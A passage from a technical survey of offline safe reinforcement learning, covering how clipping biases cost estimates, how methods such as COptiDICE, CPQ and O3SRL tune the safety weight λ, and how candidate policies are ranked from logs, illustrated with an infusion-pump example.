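Early evidence favoured FQE, especially on complex tasks. In 2019 Le and colleagues tested how accurately FQE, per-decision importance sampling and two doubly robust methods estimated the constraint cost of one policy in each of two tasks. They drew random subsets of between 10 and 100 per cent of the logs, thirty times for each size. FQE was about as accurate as the doubly robust methods on an 8-by-8 grid with holes to avoid, and much more accurate than all three other methods on the racing car task. However, the doubly robust methods relied on the poor simulator described above, so the car result doesn't show how accurate they would have been with FQE as their starting prediction.

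Voloshin and colleagues, including all three researchers who wrote that paper, then ran a much broader comparison of 33 estimators in eight environments. They obtained the true values by running each policy 10,000 times. No estimator was consistently the best. MAGIC with FQE came within 10 per cent of the best estimator in 30 per cent of the conditions, FQE alone in 24 per cent and the best form of importance sampling in 5 per cent. Prediction methods tended to do better when data were scarce and the candidate differed greatly from the behaviour policy. Combined methods did better when the model left out relevant information.

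*STITCH-OPE* (2025) uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to generate episodes for a candidate by joining shorter pieces. It compares this approach with methods including FQE, importance sampling, doubly robust estimation, density ratios and learned simulators. The tests use three simulated walking and running robots, with ten candidates each and episodes of 768 steps. They measure each method's squared error, how well it ranks the candidates, and how much reward is lost by picking its top-ranked candidate. These measures are sensible for reward, but squared error penalizes an underestimate no more than an equally large overestimate, so a method could score well while underestimating the cost of the most dangerous candidates.

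### Why clipping is cautious for reward and risky for cost

The usual response to very large weights is to clip them, replacing W with the smaller of W and some limit U. This reduces noise but lowers the estimate of a quantity that can't be negative, because clipped records count for less than they should. Lichtenberg, Buchholz and colleagues (2023) proved this for one-step decisions in *Double Clipping*, where the estimate falls short unless the expected reward in the clipped records is zero. Underestimating reward is cautious, because the policy will on average do better than estimated, but underestimating cost makes the policy look safer than it is. Tangri and Calliess prove the corresponding result for costs over many steps and show that the shortfall is at most c_max Σ_t γ^t (1 − ϱ_t), where ϱ_t is the average clipped weight at step t.

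In the ten-hour pump example, suppose that one in five patients whose dose rises every hour suffers a dangerous drop in blood pressure, and that no other patients do. The candidate raises the dose every hour for 35 per cent of patients, so its violation rate is 7.0 per cent. The coin-toss policy's rate is only 0.02 per cent, so 10,000 logged episodes contain about two violations on average. Without clipping, each violation adds 357/10,000, or 3.6 percentage points, to the estimate. About 42 per cent of the time, the logs contain at most one violation. The estimate then falls below a tolerated rate α of 5 per cent, and the candidate looks acceptable.

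Clipping the weights makes the mistake almost certain. With weights capped at 50, each violation adds only half a percentage point to the estimate, which averages 1.0 per cent. Self-normalising afterwards raises the average to only about 1.4 per cent, because it spreads the missing weight over all the remaining episodes, most of which are harmless.

Clipping the ratio at each step before multiplying is even worse. With a limit of 1, every episode with ten raises has a weight of 1, and the estimate is 0.02 per cent, which is the coin-toss policy's own rate. Tangri and Calliess prove that per-step clipping underestimates the cost by at least a certain amount, which grows with the candidate's excess cost over the existing policy and doesn't shrink with more data. They also show that the limit at each step must stay below 1/γ, or 1.01 when γ is 0.99, to keep the largest possible estimate from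 growing without bound as episodes get longer.

Clipping may not make the estimate more accurate. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tested clipping limits of 5, 10 and 50 on one-step decisions. Where the weights could reach at most 50, the median change in error was zero at every limit. Large weights tended to accompany large errors, but they indicated poor overlap between the two policies, which clipping can't fix. In a simulated advertising system, *Beyond IPS* (2026) found that limits of 10, 20 and 100 gave errors within 0.52 percentage points of one another. Both results suggest that a high limit does little harm when the weights are modest, but neither settles what happens when ratios multiply over many steps.

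Lichtenberg and colleagues propose raising the smallest weights as well as lowering the largest, so that the two biases partly cancel. In a simulation with eight actions and 300 logged decisions, this reduced the overall error. The method is less attractive for safety, because the designer no longer knows whether the estimate is too high or too low.

### Estimating the probability of staying safe

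For a cost that is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, there is a simple remedy. The designer estimates the probability that the candidate stays safe, clips that estimate, and subtracts it from 1:

P(violation) ≤ 1 − E[min(W, U)(1 − C)].

Safe episodes now count as reward. Clipping lowers the estimated probability of safety, which raises the estimated probability of a violation. For the pump with a limit of 50, the clipped estimate of the probability of staying safe averages 69 per cent, so the upper limit on the violation rate is 31 per cent. The true rate, 7 per cent, lies between this and the 1 per cent estimated by clipping the violations directly. At α = 5 per cent, the designer would correctly reject the candidate.

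The same limit equals the clipped violation rate plus one minus the average clipped weight. In the pump example, the average clipped weight is 0.70, so the calculation treats the missing 30 per cent of the candidate's behaviour as if it always ended in a violation. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) gives a more general form for any quantity between 0 and a known maximum, but it discards the heaviest records instead of reducing their weight. A designer whose cost C can be up to 20 per episode can therefore estimate 20 − C, the harm avoided, and subtract the result from 20.

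When the missing part accounts for most of the limit, as it does here, the 2012 paper recommends changing how the data are collected, because the logs cover too little of the candidate's behaviour. When the missing part is small but the estimate is still uncertain, more data of the same kind will help. Tangri and Calliess similarly use the average clipped weight as a check, since a value below 1 shows that clipping has removed something. Their guarantee assumes that no weight exceeds the clipping limit. If some do, adding the maximum shortfall to the estimate would make it cautious again.

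This problem is easy to miss when software uses a different sign convention for costs. *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (2024) analyses costs of −1 and 0, where −1 is the good outcome. With these costs, clipping moves the estimate towards 0 and so overstates the risk. If a designer codes safe episodes as 0 and violations as 1 in a program written for −1 and 0, clipping understates the risk instead. Coding safe episodes as −1 and violations as 0 makes the estimate cautious again.

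Logs that stop too early also cause underestimates, because they leave out all later costs. Tangri and Calliess correct for this by assuming the maximum cost, c_max, at every missing step, which adds γ^H c_max/(1 − γ) for records that end after H steps. If γ is 0.99 and c_max is 1, this adds 0.66 for records of 500 steps but 36.6 for records of 100. With a budget of 5, a designer whose records stop at 100 steps could not show that any candidate policy was safe, unless the task itself ends there.

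## Can training set the weight by itself?

Once the logs provide an estimate of a policy's cost, training can use it to adjust λ, much as A-Lag uses the cost of live episodes. After each round of training, the program applies the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − κ)),

where Ĉ is the current policy's estimated cost and η is a step size. Each update moves λ in the direction that lowers the Lagrangian, so the rule is a step-by-step search for the solution of the dual problem.

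In the earlier example, policy A has reward 10 and cost 8, policy B has reward 4 and cost 0, the budget is 4, and the two policies tie at λ = 0.75. If λ starts at 0 and η is 0.05, training returns A four times while λ rises in steps of 0.2 to 0.8. Training then returns B, λ falls back to 0.6, and the two policies alternate from there, so λ never settles. Neither policy costs exactly 4, but over the first 100 rounds training returns A 52 times and B 48 times, for an average cost of 4.16.

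The average comes out close to the budget because λ accumulates the excess from every round. If λ starts at zero and the lower limit never takes effect, λ equals η times the sum of the excesses so far. The average excess after T rounds is therefore λ/(ηT), which is 0.8/(0.05 × 100) = 0.16 in the example. As long as λ stays bounded, this average shrinks towards zero as T grows.

However, the running total adds up estimated costs. Suppose the program estimates A's cost as 5 instead of 8. Each round with A now raises λ by only 0.05, while each round with B still lowers it by 0.2, so the program picks A in four rounds out of five. The average estimated cost is 4, as intended, but the true average is 6.4. λ still stays near 0.75, so the error can't be detected from its value.

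### Training, estimating and averaging

Le and colleagues built a complete offline procedure around this idea in 2019. For one cost limit, each round has five steps.

1. Train a policy on r − λc with fitted Q iteration. This works like FQE, except that each target assumes the best next action instead of the action of a fixed policy.
2. Run FQE twice on the new policy, to estimate its reward and its cost.
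3. Add the policy to an equal mixture of all the policies so far, and average their estimates. Average the values of λ as well.
4. Train another policy at the average λ and estimate its reward and cost. Its score is the highest that any policy should reach at that weight. Compare it with the mixture's score at whichever permitted λ is worst for the mixture. If the gap is at most ω, stop and return the mixture.
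5. Otherwise update λ and start again.

Step 5 multiplies λ by an exponential of the excess cost and keeps λ below a cap, λ_max. (The minus sign in the published formula's exponent is probably a misprint, because it would lower the weight on an exceeded limit.) When there are several limits, their weights share the cap.

Each round takes two training runs and four runs of FQE. In theory, the method needs at most 16 λ_max² G² ln(m + 1)/ω² rounds, where λ_max is the cap, G is the highest possible cost, m is the number of limits and ω is the gap. With one limit, a highest cost of 1, a cap of 5 and a gap of 0.1, the bound is nearly 28,000 rounds.

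In practice, the gap closed quickly on FrozenLake, the grid with holes. The logs held 5,000 episodes from a policy that took the shortest path to the goal but sometimes made a random bad move. Falling into a hole had a cost of 1, and the budget was 0.1, about three quarters of the cost in the logs. In test runs, the learned policy always met the budget and did as well at reaching the goal as a policy trained by live trial and error with no safety limit. This is weak evidence that the loop finds a good λ. A fall ends the episode without reward, so avoiding holes is most of the task, and a λ of zero might have done nearly as well.

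The car-racing task was harder because its goals conflict. A fast driver cuts corners and brakes often, and Le and colleagues set the limits on braking and lane position at 75 per cent of what a driver trained without limits incurred. The program's input was images of the track, 96 by 96 pixels, and it learned from about 1,500 episodes, or 94,000 steps. The mixture broke the braking limit in several early rounds, then met both limits while completing the track about as well as the driver trained without them. The researchers also trained policies with a different learning method, fixing λ at one of the same values in each run. These policies did not keep acceptably within the limits, so a weight found with one learning method may not suit another.

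### Raising the cost estimate on purpose

In this kind of loop, errors in estimated cost matter more than errors in estimated reward. Improving a policy depends mostly on which actions earn more than others, so a reward error that affects all actions equally does no harm. But the program compares the cost estimate with a fixed budget, so an equal error in every cost estimate moves λ the wrong way. To address this, *COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) adjusts λ using an upper bound on the cost.

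COptiDICE trains a policy by learning its occupancy ratios, w(s, a). It first measures how much better each logged step turned out than expected:

e = r − λc + γν(s′) − ν(s),

where ν(s) is the learned value of being in situation s. The best ratios then follow from a formula. With a simple quadratic penalty for departing from the logs, the formula is

w = max(0, 1 + e/p),

where p is the strength of the penalty. A step that turned out exactly as expected keeps its weight of 1, one that did better by p counts double, and one that did worse by p or more drops out. Because the ratios follow directly from ν and λ, training has a single function to minimise, instead of three linked problems for the policy, its values and λ. A last step turns the ratios into a policy by imitating the logged actions in proportion to their weights.

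COptiDICE gets an upper bound on the policy's cost by reweighting the records a second time to maximize the average of w × c. The reweighted records must still describe a consistent environment, and their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real logs must stay within a limit the designer sets.

That limit can determine whether λ rises or falls. Suppose a one-step task in which every w is 1 and 2 per cent of the records are violations. A limit of 0.001 gives an upper bound of 2.7 per cent, and a limit of 0.01 gives 4.3 per cent. If the tolerated rate α is 3 per cent, λ falls with the first limit and rises with the second. Reweighting also can't account for harms that are absent from the records, so logs without any violations give an upper bound of zero at any limit.

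Lee and colleagues tested the bound on 10,000 small random tasks with a cost limit of 0.1 and between 10 and 2,000 logged episodes. When the behaviour policy had a cost of 0.11, slightly over the limit, only the version with the upper bound generally met the limit. Staying close to the logs did not help the other methods, because the logged behaviour was over the limit. The bound reduced the reward when data were scarce. On four simulated robots, the version without the bound often violated the constraint, and the full method violated it less often.

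Xu and colleagues took a different approach in 2021 with constraints penalized Q-learning (CPQ), which treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe. A neural network first learns to compress and reconstruct the logged actions. If the compressed form of a new action is unusual enough, the program counts the action as unfamiliar and raises its estimated cost to about 1.5 times the limit. When the program then learns the reward, it treats any action whose estimated cost exceeds the limit as earning nothing from that point on.

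CPQ has no λ in its policy update. Xu and colleagues tried subtracting λ times the raised cost and found this worked poorly, because the distortion spreads to familiar actions that resemble the unfamiliar ones. The designer instead has to choose the threshold for counting an action as unfamiliar and the factor of 1.5. CPQ also values unsafe actions at zero, which works only if rewards can't be negative. If every action in a task earns a negative reward, an unsafe action valued at zero looks like the best one.

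Hong and colleagues later got less favourable results for both methods on five DSRL tasks, averaged over budgets of 10, 20 and 40. COptiDICE exceeded the budget on four tasks, with costs of 2.6 to 5 times the budget. CPQ exceeded it on one, at 1.27 times the budget, but earned almost no reward on the two tasks with a four-legged robot. The upper bound in COptiDICE accounts for chance variation in the logged records but takes the ratios w as given, so it does not protect against errors in those ratios.

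### Which policies the logs have to cover

Adjusting λ during training can go wrong even when the logs cover the final policy well. The program raises or lowers λ based on the estimated cost of the policy it has just trained. Early in training, when λ is still far from its final value, that policy may be unsafe and reach situations missing from the logs. The cost estimate may then be poor enough to move λ in the wrong direction.

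In their 2023 analysis, Hong and colleagues set the penalty weight λ to its cap when the policy's estimated cost is over budget and to zero otherwise. They prove that the average of the trained policies comes close to the best reward and to the budget, but only if the logs cover every candidate policy. Halving the allowed error quadruples the number of logged steps required, and so does halving the gap between the budget and the cost of a policy known to be safe. With a smaller gap, the optimal λ can be larger, and errors in the cost estimate have a larger effect.

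The theorem by Hong and colleagues also weakens an assumption in the analysis by Le and colleagues. The earlier proof assumes a set of functions that can reproduce every round of regression targets exactly, and adding functions to the set can break that condition. Hong and colleagues instead assume that one set contains the true long-run values of each policy and a second contains the occupancy ratio of an optimal policy. But when they tested a practical version on the same five DSRL tasks, it exceeded the budget on four, by factors of 2.3 to 3.5.

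*Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) presents PDOCRL, a method that needs the logs to cover only one optimal policy rather than every candidate. PDOCRL never evaluates the intermediate policies it produces during training. Like COptiDICE, it learns occupancy ratios, and it optimises only averages over logged steps. The designer must know an upper limit on how much more often any pair of situation and action occurs under the optimal policy than in the logs. The error in reward and cost then shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of logged steps.

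The proof still requires a rich enough set of functions. A solution to the dual problem is a saddle point, where no other policy would raise the Lagrangian and no other λ would lower it. Ko and colleagues show that a program restricted to a set of functions can find a false saddle point even when the set includes the optimal solution. They rule this out by requiring the set to contain the long-run values of all policies. They also give an example with two situations and two actions in which COptiDICE's imitation step often returns the wrong policy, although the ratios it uses would identify the right one if the behaviour policy were known.

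Requiring the logs to cover only the optimal policy is much less demanding than requiring them to cover every policy, but a designer can't confirm that the logs meet this requirement, because the optimal policy is what the designer is trying to find. If no doctor in the records has tried the best way to dose a patient within the safety budget, the theorem doesn't apply, and the logs may not reveal this.

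### A bandit that chooses among five weights

The most recent of these methods, O3SRL, avoids the separate cost estimates. Chemingui and colleagues object that running FQE four times a round is slow and that its errors can build up from one round to the next. They replace the continuous λ with a short list of k weights and use a bandit algorithm called EXP3 to choose among them. A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one option, receives only that option's result, and adjusts its later choices accordingly.

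1. Give each of the k weights the same probability.
2. Draw one weight at random and compute r′ = r − λ(c − (1 − γ)κ) for every logged step.
3. Train the current policy on r′ for ten small steps, continuing from where the last round ended.
4. Take the learning program's own estimate V of the policy's value on r′, and multiply the probability of the drawn weight by exp(−ηV/P), where P is that probability. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and return to step 2.

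The minus sign makes weights less likely when the policy scores well under them, which raises the penalty on a costly policy. For example, a policy with reward 60, cost 15 and a budget of 5 scores 60 at λ = 0 and 10 at λ = 5, so λ = 0 loses more probability. If the cost were 1, the scores would be 60 and 80, and λ = 5 would lose more. Dividing by P corrects for the program drawing some weights less often than others.

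O3SRL still relies on an estimate from the logs, because the program that trains the policy also produces V. The proof assumes that V is correct on average. If the program underestimates the cost of actions missing from the logs, V will be too high, especially at heavier weights, and the bandit will move away from those weights when it should move towards them.

The theorem says that the average of all the trained policies, together with the average λ, is within a certain error of a saddle point:

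error ≤ learning error + H√(2k ln k/T) + H/k, with H = 1/(1 − γ).

The learning error depends on how well the logs cover good policies, and with good coverage it falls as 1/√n. The middle term is the error from having to find out which weight works, and it shrinks as the number of rounds T grows. The last term comes from having only k weights to choose from. With γ at 0.99, five weights and 10,000 rounds, as in the experiments, the last two terms are 4 and 20 units of reward, respectively. The highest possible total reward after rescaling is 90, so the bound is very loose.

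It also doesn't cover the software that Chemingui and colleagues tested. They train for only ten steps each round instead of to completion, and they return the last policy because storing every policy would take too much memory. In the example at the start of this section, the last policy is either A, which uses twice the budget, or B, which leaves the budget unused.

The experiments used eight DSRL tasks with a strict budget of 5. The researchers trained each method three times from different random starting points (seeds) and ran every policy for 20 episodes. In the table, costs are multiples of the budget, and the figures after ± are standard deviations across seeds. BEAR-Lag is a standard offline learning method with an automatically adjusted λ.

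| Task | O3SRL reward | O3SRL cost | CPQ cost | COptiDICE cost | BEAR-Lag cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.25 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 2.20 | 10.83 | 18.60 |
| CarRun | 0.96 | 0.02 ± 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 30.17 |
| DroneRun | 0.32 | 0.68 ± 1.18 | 2.35 | 15.02 | 14.85 |
| AntRun | 0.33 | 0.14 ± 0.10 | 0.05 | 3.26 | 0.00 |
| BallCircle | 0.62 | 0.06 ± 0.07 | 1.11 | 9.41 | 10.92 |
| CarCircle | 0.66 | 0.11 ± 0.16 | 0.00 | 10.82 | 7.39 |
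| DroneCircle | 0.49 | 0.23 ± 0.34 | 0.70 | 3.68 | 15.40 |
| AntCircle | 0.48 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 | 17.40 | 19.00 |

O3SRL was the only one of nine methods whose average cost was within the budget on all eight tasks. On two of those tasks, it also had the highest reward among the methods within budget. COptiDICE and BEAR-Lag each exceeded the budget on seven of the eight. On seven other tasks with a budget of 10, O3SRL stayed within budget on six, and its cost on the other was 1.31 times the budget.

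On DroneRun, the three trained policies had an average cost of 0.68, which is within the budget, but one of them had a cost of about twice the budget. Costs can't be negative, so the standard deviation could be as high as the reported 1.18 only if one cost was about 2 and the other two were close to zero. A designer deploys only one policy, and couldn't tell without test flights whether it was the one over budget. A repeat with six seeds gave a cost of 0.74 ± 0.67.

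### The cap on the weight

The designer still has to choose settings for all of these methods that adjust λ from cost estimates, and the cap λ_max can matter as much as a fixed λ would. Exceeding the budget by x lowers a policy's score by at most λ_max × x. If the extra reward is larger than that, training will keep returning the unsafe policy however long it runs. In the example with A and B, if the cap is 0.5, A scores highest at every permitted weight, although its cost is twice the budget.

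The stopping test used by Le and colleagues shows how much room this leaves. Suppose the estimates are exact and the final gap is at most ω. The mixture's score at λ_max is then no more than ω below R*, the best reward within budget, so

excess cost ≤ (R − R* + ω)/λ_max,

where R is the mixture's own reward. A higher cap reduces the permitted excess. The published theorem has a similar term, 2(V + ω)/λ_max, plus the errors of FQE. But its V is the highest reward plus λ_max times the highest cost, so part of the term stays the same size however high the cap.

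Once the cap is above the optimal weight λ*, the limit becomes much tighter. Extra cost x can then raise the best reward by at most λ*x, which turns the inequality into

excess cost ≤ ω/(λ_max − λ*).

If λ* is 0.75, the cap is 5 and the gap is 0.1, the excess is at most 0.024. The designer doesn't know λ*, but can find an upper bound on it from a policy whose cost is known to be below the budget, as described earlier. Hong and colleagues assume that the designer knows how far below the budget such a policy's cost is, and they set the cap from that margin. For rewards of at most 1 per step, γ of 0.99 and a budget of 5, their formula gives a cap of at least 21, even if some policy has zero cost.

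Chemingui and colleagues used a cap of 5. They argue that any positive cap would do, because at the optimum either λ or the excess cost is zero, so changing λ leaves the Lagrangian of the best policy unchanged. This overlooks the other policies, whose scores do change. At λ = 0.5 the even mixture of A and B still has a Lagrangian of 7, but A has 8 and wins. Their own experiments with three caps, again at a budget of 5, also show that the choice matters:

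| Cap on λ | DroneCircle reward | DroneCircle cost | CarCircle cost | DroneRun cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79 | 13.32 | 8.07 | 1.93 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 |

With a cap of 2, average cost exceeded the budget on five of the eight tasks. Doubling the cap from 5 to 10 made the drone in DroneCircle safer but cut its reward by a quarter.

The cap explains only part of the failure at 2. In the fixed-weight runs on the same task, a constant λ of about 1.12 gave a cost of 2.47 times the budget. The bandit could select a weight of 2, but it still produced a policy with a cost of 13.32 times the budget. Holding λ at the cap would very probably have been safer.

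The spacing of the weights below the cap matters too. With five evenly spaced weights from 0 to 5, the drone in DroneCircle stayed at zero cost and a reward of about 0.45 when the budget rose from 5 to 40. That is close to the result for a fixed weight of 2.5, the average of the five, so the bandit may have done little more than average the penalties. The reward at a budget of 40 rose to 0.65 only when Chemingui and colleagues multiplied the middle weights by (5/κ)^0.3, which moved them towards zero. Much of the adjustment to a looser budget therefore came from a formula with two constants that the researchers had chosen.

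Another setting is the number of training steps between updates of λ. DroneRun's cost was 0.68 times the budget with ten steps between updates, 1.10 times with one step, and 3.72 times with a hundred. The paper reports six configurations for DroneRun, including those with different caps and evenly spaced weights, and the average cost met the budget in two of them. Even in the safest configuration, with a cap of 10, the standard deviation implies that one policy in three slightly exceeded the budget.

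All these comparisons come from running the policies in the simulator. A designer could not have learned directly from the DroneCircle task's logs that a cap of 2 was dangerous and a cap of 5 was not. Without live trials, the designer would have to train a candidate policy for each cap, spacing and update interval, and then use the logs to compare the policies' costs.

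## How well can candidate policies be ranked from logs?

Offline policy selection means choosing one of several trained candidates using logged data alone. The designer estimates each candidate's value, ranks them and picks the best. For reward, this is easier than off-policy evaluation, because estimates that are all wrong by the same amount still give the right order. But a shared error in the cost estimates can make every candidate look safe.

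### Measuring the quality of a ranking

Researchers test selection methods in simulators, where they can run every candidate to find its true value and compare the estimated order with the true one. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the two orders match, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Regret@k is the true value of the best candidate in the whole set minus that of the best among the k candidates with the highest estimates. If the best candidate earns 100 and the top-ranked one earns 90, regret@1 is 10. With a larger k, the designer would have to run all k candidates to find the best of them, so only regret@1 applies when live trials are ruled out.

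Neither measure shows how bad the other candidates on a shortlist are. Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, give an example with two estimators that have the same mean squared error, a rank correlation of 0.413 and a regret@1 of zero. One underestimates some good policies and the other overestimates some poor ones, so only the second puts poor policies in its top three. To capture this difference, they borrow a ratio from finance:

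SharpeRatio@k = (best true value in the top k − value of the behaviour policy) / standard deviation of the true values in the top k.

Which estimator performed best often depended on the measure. In 59 of 70 trials, ten on each of seven simulated control tasks, the estimator with the lowest regret was not the one with the highest SharpeRatio@5.

The ratio is still a poor measure of safety. It counts any spread in value as risk, even if every policy on the shortlist is acceptable. In another of Kiyohara and colleagues' examples, it gives a higher score to a random ranking than to a cautious estimator when the existing policy is already good. It is also undefined for a single choice, since one value has no spread. A designer who will deploy one candidate needs to know how often the chosen candidate exceeds the cost budget, and by how much.

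### Good rankings on robots, poor ones on Atari

The most encouraging early results come from Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 256 policies for each of a range of simulated tasks, the hardest of which was controlling a humanoid body from camera images. For each task, 64 policies imitated the logged actions, and 128 used critic regularized regression (CRR), which imitates mainly the actions that a learned value function rates highly. The other 64 used D4PG, which maximises the learned value without trying to stay close to the logged actions. The policies also differed in network size, learning rate and training time. The researchers ran each policy for 100 episodes to find its true value.

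The value functions learned in training overestimated the policies' values on every task. On the humanoid tasks, they ranked the D4PG policies highest, although these were actually the worst. Estimating the values again with FQE reduced the error. The rank correlation between estimated and actual values then exceeded 0.9 on most tasks for imitation and CRR, but remained low for D4PG on the humanoid tasks. Training that keeps a policy close to the logged actions, as imitation and CRR do, therefore makes its value easier to estimate.

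These results are less reassuring for a choice made entirely offline. The regret for imitation and CRR was often close to zero, but this was regret@5, which assumes five live trials. The candidates also varied fairly widely in performance, which made them easier to rank. FQE had access to the same logs as training, which is a particular danger with cost, because a policy trained to avoid whatever looked harmful in those logs will tend to look harmless when the designer evaluates it on them.

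Results on two Atari video games, Breakout and Seaquest, were much worse. In *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained candidates with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a standard offline method, and varied the training time and how conservative the method was. They split a million logged steps evenly between training and selection. Neither FQE nor their own selection method consistently beat picking a candidate at random.

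A shortage of data may explain part of this. Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that FQE ranked Atari policies well with a million logged steps but much less well with fewer. The candidates in the 2026 experiment were probably also harder to tell apart, because each set came from either the first or the second half of training.

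### When choosing is as hard as measuring

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues also prove that selection can need as much data as evaluation. They show how to turn any reliable selection method into an evaluation method. To find the value of one policy, a designer adds a first step to the task, with a choice between ending the episode for a known reward r and starting the original task under that policy. A reliable selection method will pick the better option, which reveals whether the policy is worth more than r. Repeating this with different values of r narrows down the policy's value as closely as the designer likes.

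Similarly, checking whether a policy meets a cost budget is, in general, no easier than estimating its cost. If a procedure could always determine whether a policy's cost was below κ, for any κ, the designer could use it to find the cost by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. For a cost between 0 and 20, ten checks would narrow the range to about 0.02.

In the worst case, the number of logged episodes needed grows at least as fast as A^(H−1)/ε², where A is the number of actions, H is the number of steps and ε is the allowed loss. For a two-action task like the infusion pump, each extra step doubles this bound. Extra candidates increase the number needed much less. If the data needed for evaluation grows as ln(1/δ)/ε², then choosing among 405 candidates with δ at 5 per cent takes about twelve times as many episodes as evaluating one.

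The worst case doesn't always apply. If all the candidates are equally good, any choice is right, however hard their value is to estimate. Equal costs don't help in the same way when there is a cost budget, because all the candidates may exceed it. FQE can also work with a reasonable amount of data if the logs cover every candidate and the chosen type of function fits the task.

### Selecting by Bellman error

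A designer can also select candidates by checking the value functions that many offline methods learn during training. In a correct value function, the prediction for each step equals, on average, the reward at that step plus the discounted prediction for the next. The Bellman error measures how far a function departs from this rule. A simple estimate is the average squared difference across the logged steps, but this also counts differences due to chance.

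For example, suppose a treatment decision is equally likely to lead to a state with a future cost of 10 or one with a future cost of 0. The correct function predicts 5, then 10 or 0. Its first prediction always differs from its second by 5, for a squared error of 25, and its second is exact. A wrong function that predicts 3, then 5.5 or 0.5, has average squared errors of 6.25 and 10.25. These total 16.5, compared with 25 for the correct function. Choosing the lower total would therefore select a function that understates the expected cost by 40 per cent.

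Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues avoid this with identifiable Bellman error selection (IBES). They train a second network to predict the difference from the situation and action. The network can't predict chance variation, so its predictions capture only systematic error. The regression has fixed targets, so the designer can use held-out logs to choose the network's size.

IBES can need less data than FQE in two situations. The first is a deterministic environment, where there is no chance variation to remove. The second is a stochastic environment where one candidate's value function is nearly correct, because its errors are then close to zero and a small network can learn them. In tests on two simple control tasks, IBES often did better than FQE when there were few episodes. When FQE failed, it was often because it greatly overestimated one candidate. Using FQE to shortlist ten candidates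 and IBES to choose among them worked consistently well.

However, IBES needs at least one value function close to optimal, and logs that cover an optimal policy as well as all the candidates. A designer often can't check either condition. On Breakout, when the candidates came from early in training, IBES tended to pick the least trained ones. Their predictions were small, which probably made their errors small too.

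Bellman errors also can't be used to choose the safety weight λ. Each candidate is trained to maximise r − λc for its own λ, so the value functions estimate returns under different reward functions. The value function trained at λ = 0 could have zero Bellman error and still belong to the most dangerous policy. Comparing Bellman errors can help to choose a network size or stopping time at a given λ, but choosing between weights requires an estimate of each policy's cost.

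### Who tunes the evaluator?

FQE's estimates depend on its own settings, so a designer who uses FQE to tune training must tune FQE first. Zhang and Jiang call this a "chicken-and-egg situation". Paine and colleagues used default settings for FQE and left open how to choose them. They varied only FQE's training time, on some of the simpler tasks, and found that it made little difference.

Several methods address this by running FQE with different settings and choosing among the results. Zhang and Jiang's method, BVFT-PE, compares the resulting functions in pairs. For each pair, it groups the logged steps so that both functions are nearly constant within each group. It then averages the observed cost plus the predicted future cost over each group, which removes most of the chance variation. A correct function should match these averages. Each function's score is its largest mismatch across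 all its pairings, and the method selects the function with the lowest score. The designer doesn't have to choose a new type of function, because the groups come from the functions being compared. The only remaining setting is how fine to make the groups, and the method tries several values and keeps the one with the smallest mismatch.

An earlier version, BVFT, ranks policies using the value functions learned during their training. On five Atari games it did about as well with 50,000 logged steps as FQE did with a million. On three simulated robots, where the value functions were poor, it did no better than random choice. Zhang and Jiang then ran FQE with several settings for each robot policy and used BVFT-PE to choose among the results. The rankings were about as good as, or better than, those from the best single FQE setting. But FQE still needed a million logged steps, and the theoretical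 guarantee is weak because, with γ at 0.99 and a coverage coefficient of 16, it allows an error 1,800 times the greatest error in the best available function.

Miyaguchi compares the settings during FQE's repeated regressions instead of comparing the final functions. In each round, the method measures how much worse each setting predicts the targets than the best setting does, then combines these shortfalls across rounds. One version has no settings of its own, so it doesn't need another method to tune it. However, its error bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the amount of data. Ignoring constants, with γ at 0.99 and perfect coverage, bringing the part of the bound due to limited data below 1 takes about 10¹⁶ logged steps.

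A more recent method, LSTD-Tournament, comes from Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*. For costs, the score of a function Q_i is

max over k of |average of Q_k(s, a) × (Q_i(s, a) − c − γQ_i(s′, a′))|,

where a′ is the action that the policy would take in s′. The differences of a correct function average zero in every situation, so they still average zero when multiplied by another function's predictions. Because this method never squares the differences, chance variation cancels out. In theory, halving the error takes four times as much data, compared with sixteen times for BVFT-PE. The theory assumes that one of the functions is exactly right.

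The researchers tested the method on a simulated hopping robot with 3,200 logged steps. The candidate functions came from fifteen versions of the simulator that differed in gravity or noise. LSTD-Tournament was reliable throughout, while some competing methods did better in certain versions and failed badly in others. Most of the methods became less accurate when the logs covered less of the policy's behaviour.

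Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026) point out in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* that the guarantee for LSTD-Tournament weakens when the candidate functions are nearly proportional, as may happen with similar FQE settings. Their own method multiplies by the differences between candidate functions, and its guarantee doesn't require any function to be exactly right. They also show that the version of LSTD-Tournament used in the hopping-robot tests can do poorly when the functions differ mainly in rare situations that are missing from the held-out data, and these situations matter most to a designer worried about rare harm.

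No method based on Bellman errors can make up for missing records. In the infusion pump example, suppose that no logged patient had a tenth raise. Under one cost function, a tenth raise causes a violation 20 per cent of the time, and under another, 2 per cent. Both functions can be consistent with every logged step, so these methods have no systematic error to detect. For the candidate that raises the dose with probability 0.9 every hour, the first function gives a violation rate of 7.0 per cent and the second gives 0.7 per cent. If the tolerated rate is 5 per cent, the candidate looks unsafe under the first function and safe under the second.

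### Ranking by reward within a cost budget

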